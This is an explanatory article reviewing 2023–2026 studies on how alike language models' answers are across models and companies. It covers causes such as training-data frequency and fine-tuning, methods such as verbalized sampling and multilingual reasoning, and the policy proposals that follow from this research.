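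*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) found that answers from different companies' models have become more alike. The study collected one answer per prompt from each of 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, and measured how far apart in meaning the answers from different companies' models were. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On 100 requests drawn from real chatbot use, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

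These results can both be true, because Wright and colleagues measured the range of claims within each model, while Patel and colleagues measured the distance between companies' models. GPT-5 could make a wider range of claims about the Berlin Wall than GPT-3.5 did and still suggest the same use for a brick as its competitors. The decline may also be partly due to style, because length and formatting can affect measures of meaning. When Parikh tried such a measure in a pilot, one model stood out mainly because its answers were wordy and formatted differently.

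One-word answers avoid that problem, and they show no general trend. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave answers closer to those of other models, but several recent Claude models moved away from the common answers. The overall decline was no longer statistically significant once Parikh separated small models from large ones. The improvement that Wright and colleagues found in essays may therefore not extend to short recommendations, which the joint study examined.

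Language models' short answers become even more alike when they are requested in JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, repeated 31 of the one-word requests but asked for the replies in JSON. When the request was simply to pick a word, "serendipity" rose from 41 to 64 per cent of the answers. Individual models repeated themselves only slightly more, so the change was mainly that different models moved towards the same favourites. Only six models showed a statistically significant change on their own, all towards the common answers. A travel app that requests suggestions in JSON might therefore offer a narrower choice than the same model's chat page.

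### Why do the same answers keep winning?

Shur-Ofry and colleagues attribute the narrowness of the models' answers mainly to how often items occur in the training data. Parikh tested a simple version of this explanation using a list of word frequencies. The models' most common answer was also the answer with the highest frequency on the list in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", yet it made up only four of 828 vegetable answers. If models had named words in proportion to their frequency, the most common answer would have made up about 12 per cent of answers on average, but it made up 63 per cent.

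This test does not rule out Shur-Ofry's version of the argument, which was about how often a title appears near words such as "best television series". People may write about potatoes more often but still choose a carrot when they need an example of a vegetable. Base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training, provide some evidence for her version. When Parikh compared the probabilities that base models gave to about six popular answers per category, the eventual favourite already came first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance.

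Later training makes the favourite much more dominant. Parikh followed three open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. The largest change came with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good responses. In the largest model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the common favourite rose from 23 to 54 per cent, and entropy fell from 3.2 bits to 1.4. Some of the drop in entropy comes from the model learning to answer the question at all, since a base model often continues the text in some other way.

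Preference training usually comes next. People or other models choose between pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones. This can narrow the answers further because raters tend to favour familiar-sounding text, a tendency that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls "typicality bias". Murthy, Ullman and Hu made the same connection in a 2025 conference paper subtitled "Alignment reduces language models' conceptual diversity". Research summarised in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) also found less conceptual diversity in aligned models than in the instruction-tuned models they came from, and far less than in human populations.

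In Parikh's tests, however, preference training had only a small effect. Entropy in OLMo 3.1 32B fell from 1.4 to 1.2 bits, and in another model, Tülu 3, the answers moved slightly away from the common favourites. Tests of one-word answers may miss a narrowing of ideas or opinions in longer text.

Frequency also can't explain why a model leaves out views that are well represented in its training data. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran call this "generative monoculture". In their example, models write only positive reviews of books that had a mixed reception.

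The joint study's explanation is therefore incomplete. Text prediction seems to determine which answers a model favors at first, and later training makes the model favor them more. This matters for policy because developers can change the later stages without building a new model from scratch. Two DeepSeek models with the same base show how much difference later training can make. One gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories, while the other did so in only seven.

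### Do different models give different answers?

Pooling and Shur-Ofry's idea of second AI opinions both depend on models differing from one another. *We're Different, We're the Same* compared 102 people with seven models on creativity tests and found that the models resembled one another more than the people did. Each model came from a different company, so a shared developer could not explain the similarity. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but the people's answers still varied more.

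*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of the question, and is larger than Shur-Ofry and colleagues' study. It collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from more than 70 models, and reported results for 25 of the models in detail. Answers were scored for similarity in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. Answers from the same model averaged above 0.8 for 79 per cent of the requests, and averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

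Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the scores of answers to unrelated requests, which were only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar pairs of models in Jiang and colleagues' study.

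Some of the effect remained. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of the pairs that Jiang and colleagues had reported for one sampling method. Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had collected human answers to the same requests. In their own sample, four fifths of the metaphors for time compared it to a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity.

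This criticism applies less to the joint study because it counted names and had a human baseline, though a small one. Shur-Ofry and her coauthors had rejected similarity scores as unsuitable for lists of names.

Parikh also counted exact answers, and the results are discouraging for pooling. In the 14 categories with full human data, Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer. The favourite took 75 per cent of the models' votes, compared with 34 per cent of people's. In a category with exactly those shares, three randomly chosen models would all name the favourite about 42 per cent of the time, and three people about 4 per cent. Models that don't name the favourite often give the same second choice. Mustard made up 91 per cent of the condiment answers other than ketchup.

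One likely reason is that companies use similar methods to train their models on overlapping collections of web text, as *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests. The models in the joint study overlapped in the same way.

The choice of models also matters. The mainstream assistants from large companies were the most alike in Parikh's tests, while models with lighter training or a distinctive persona gave more unusual answers. But some of those answers were wrong. Parikh checked 22 answers that only Phi-4, the most unusual model, had given, and found 15 valid.

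### Are there better simple methods?

A vague request for variety can replace one common answer with another. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits, up from four for the plain request, but durian and rambutan made up 78 per cent of the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar result when they asked for metaphors in the style of a poet who avoids clichés. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a rise that was not statistically significant.

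Verbalized sampling means asking the model for several answers and the probability of each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives an example in which the model is asked for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model that would nearly always tell the same joke now has to write four others, and each has a chance of reaching the user.

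The probabilities may not add much, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about the same as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers at once. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o reached 93 per cent coverage with the plain request and 87 per cent when also asked for probabilities. For someone choosing a city to visit, a longer list is also more useful than a random pick, because it shows that alternatives exist.

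*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes another method, String Seed of Thought, which prompts the model to write a random string of characters and then derive its answer from it. Different strings can lead to different answers. However, the model samples the string itself, so the string could repeat at a very low temperature. Unlike the diversity prompt, a random string does not specify what kind of variety the user wants.

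Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) varied the language of this reasoning. They started it with the phrase "Okay, the user is asking", translated into one of 15 languages, and the model usually continued in that language. A second phrase then switched the model back to English for the final answer. Xu and Zhang cite the joint study as earlier work on pooling and on varying prompts.

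On one set of 100 open-ended questions, the model Qwen3-8B gave about 4.3 different answers in 15 attempts when it always reasoned in English, and 6.6 when it reasoned in a different language each time. Reasoning in a single language other than English also increased the variety of answers, and lowered the average quality score by only one to two points out of 100.

Xu and Zhang also compared their method with two from the joint study, raising the temperature and asking directly for variety. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how evenly the models spread their answers to multiple-choice questions about values.

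| | Reasoning in English | Higher temperature | Request for novel answers | Question in 15 languages | Reasoning in 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0 | 39.0 | 52.7 | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 38.0 | 45.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.1 | 43.6 | 53.4 | 46.1 | 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 52.3 | 60.1 | 54.7 | 67.2 | 73.3 |

Reasoning in 15 languages worked best for every model except Qwen3-32B, for which the simple request worked best. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 helped much less than the increase in the joint study, perhaps because that increase started from 0.3. An even spread does not prove that the answers represent real cultures well, and Xu and Zhang acknowledge that they used it only as a stand-in for cultural pluralism.

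Ordinary users usually can't control the language a model reasons in, but they can translate a question and ask it several times. This also beat English reasoning for all four models. It might help with the television series that models named, which were almost all in English, though none of these studies tested that.

Many chatbots already let the model consult web pages. In tests by Wright and colleagues, this raised the effective number of claims by about 70 per cent on average. The gain was larger for American topics than for topics from many other countries, probably because the search ran from the United States.

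### Does the evidence support the policy advice?

Shur-Ofry and colleagues recommend that developers build diversity features into their products and that policymakers make diversity an explicit principle of AI ethics and regulation. They also recommend teaching the public that models tend to give uniform answers, and keeping a range of competing models on the market.

The case for product features is the strongest. The joint study showed that simple changes can bring out answers a model otherwise rarely gives, and later work has added more ways to do this. But a temperature control looks less promising than it did in 2023. When Parikh set the temperature to zero, 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards, gave answers that varied as much as before, so the setting apparently had no effect on them. Longer lists, web search and prompts that the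 company adds in the background would not depend on the temperature setting.

Jiang and colleagues argue that developers should also preserve diversity during training, because otherwise users have to find the right settings themselves. The difference between the two DeepSeek models suggests that developers can do this.

Better public understanding would probably help, but the evidence is indirect, since none of these studies tested whether people who know about the problem get more varied answers. The advice would also have to be specific. Adding "answer from diverse perspectives" before the question barely increased the number of different television series named, and asking for an unusual fruit mostly produced durian and rambutan. Asking for ten series from ten countries seems more promising.

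The argument for competition is weaker. The authors accept that few people will consult several models, but they expect people who use different models to see different answers. That works only if the models' ordinary answers differ, and their baseline results and the later studies both show heavy overlap. Another company offering a similar assistant would add little diversity. The evidence better supports keeping models with different training data and methods on the market, which competition may or may not achieve.

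To support diversity as a legal principle, the authors cite recital 27 of the European Union's AI Act, which they say stresses the importance of exposure to diverse content. Recitals explain the purposes of an EU law but do not create duties by themselves, so an explicit rule would go further.

The experiments can show that answers are narrow, but not that this harms society. The revised paper cautions that its results do not establish effects on democracy, social tolerance or cultural markets. The closest evidence comes from a writing experiment by Doshi and Hauser, described in *We're Different, We're the Same*. People who used GPT-4 wrote more creative stories than people working alone, but their stories were more alike. This shows that a model can narrow the range of what people write, at least in the short term, but not that it makes them less tolerant.

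A lawmaker could still decide that cultural diversity is worth protecting without proof of harm, as governments do when they fund public broadcasting. A rule to protect it would need to define what companies must measure. GPT-5 would look like progress if judged by the number of claims it makes, but recent models in general would look worse if judged by how much their answers differ from those of competing models. The revised paper recommends regular checks of new model versions, and a fixed public set of questions like Parikh's would make the results comparable across releases.
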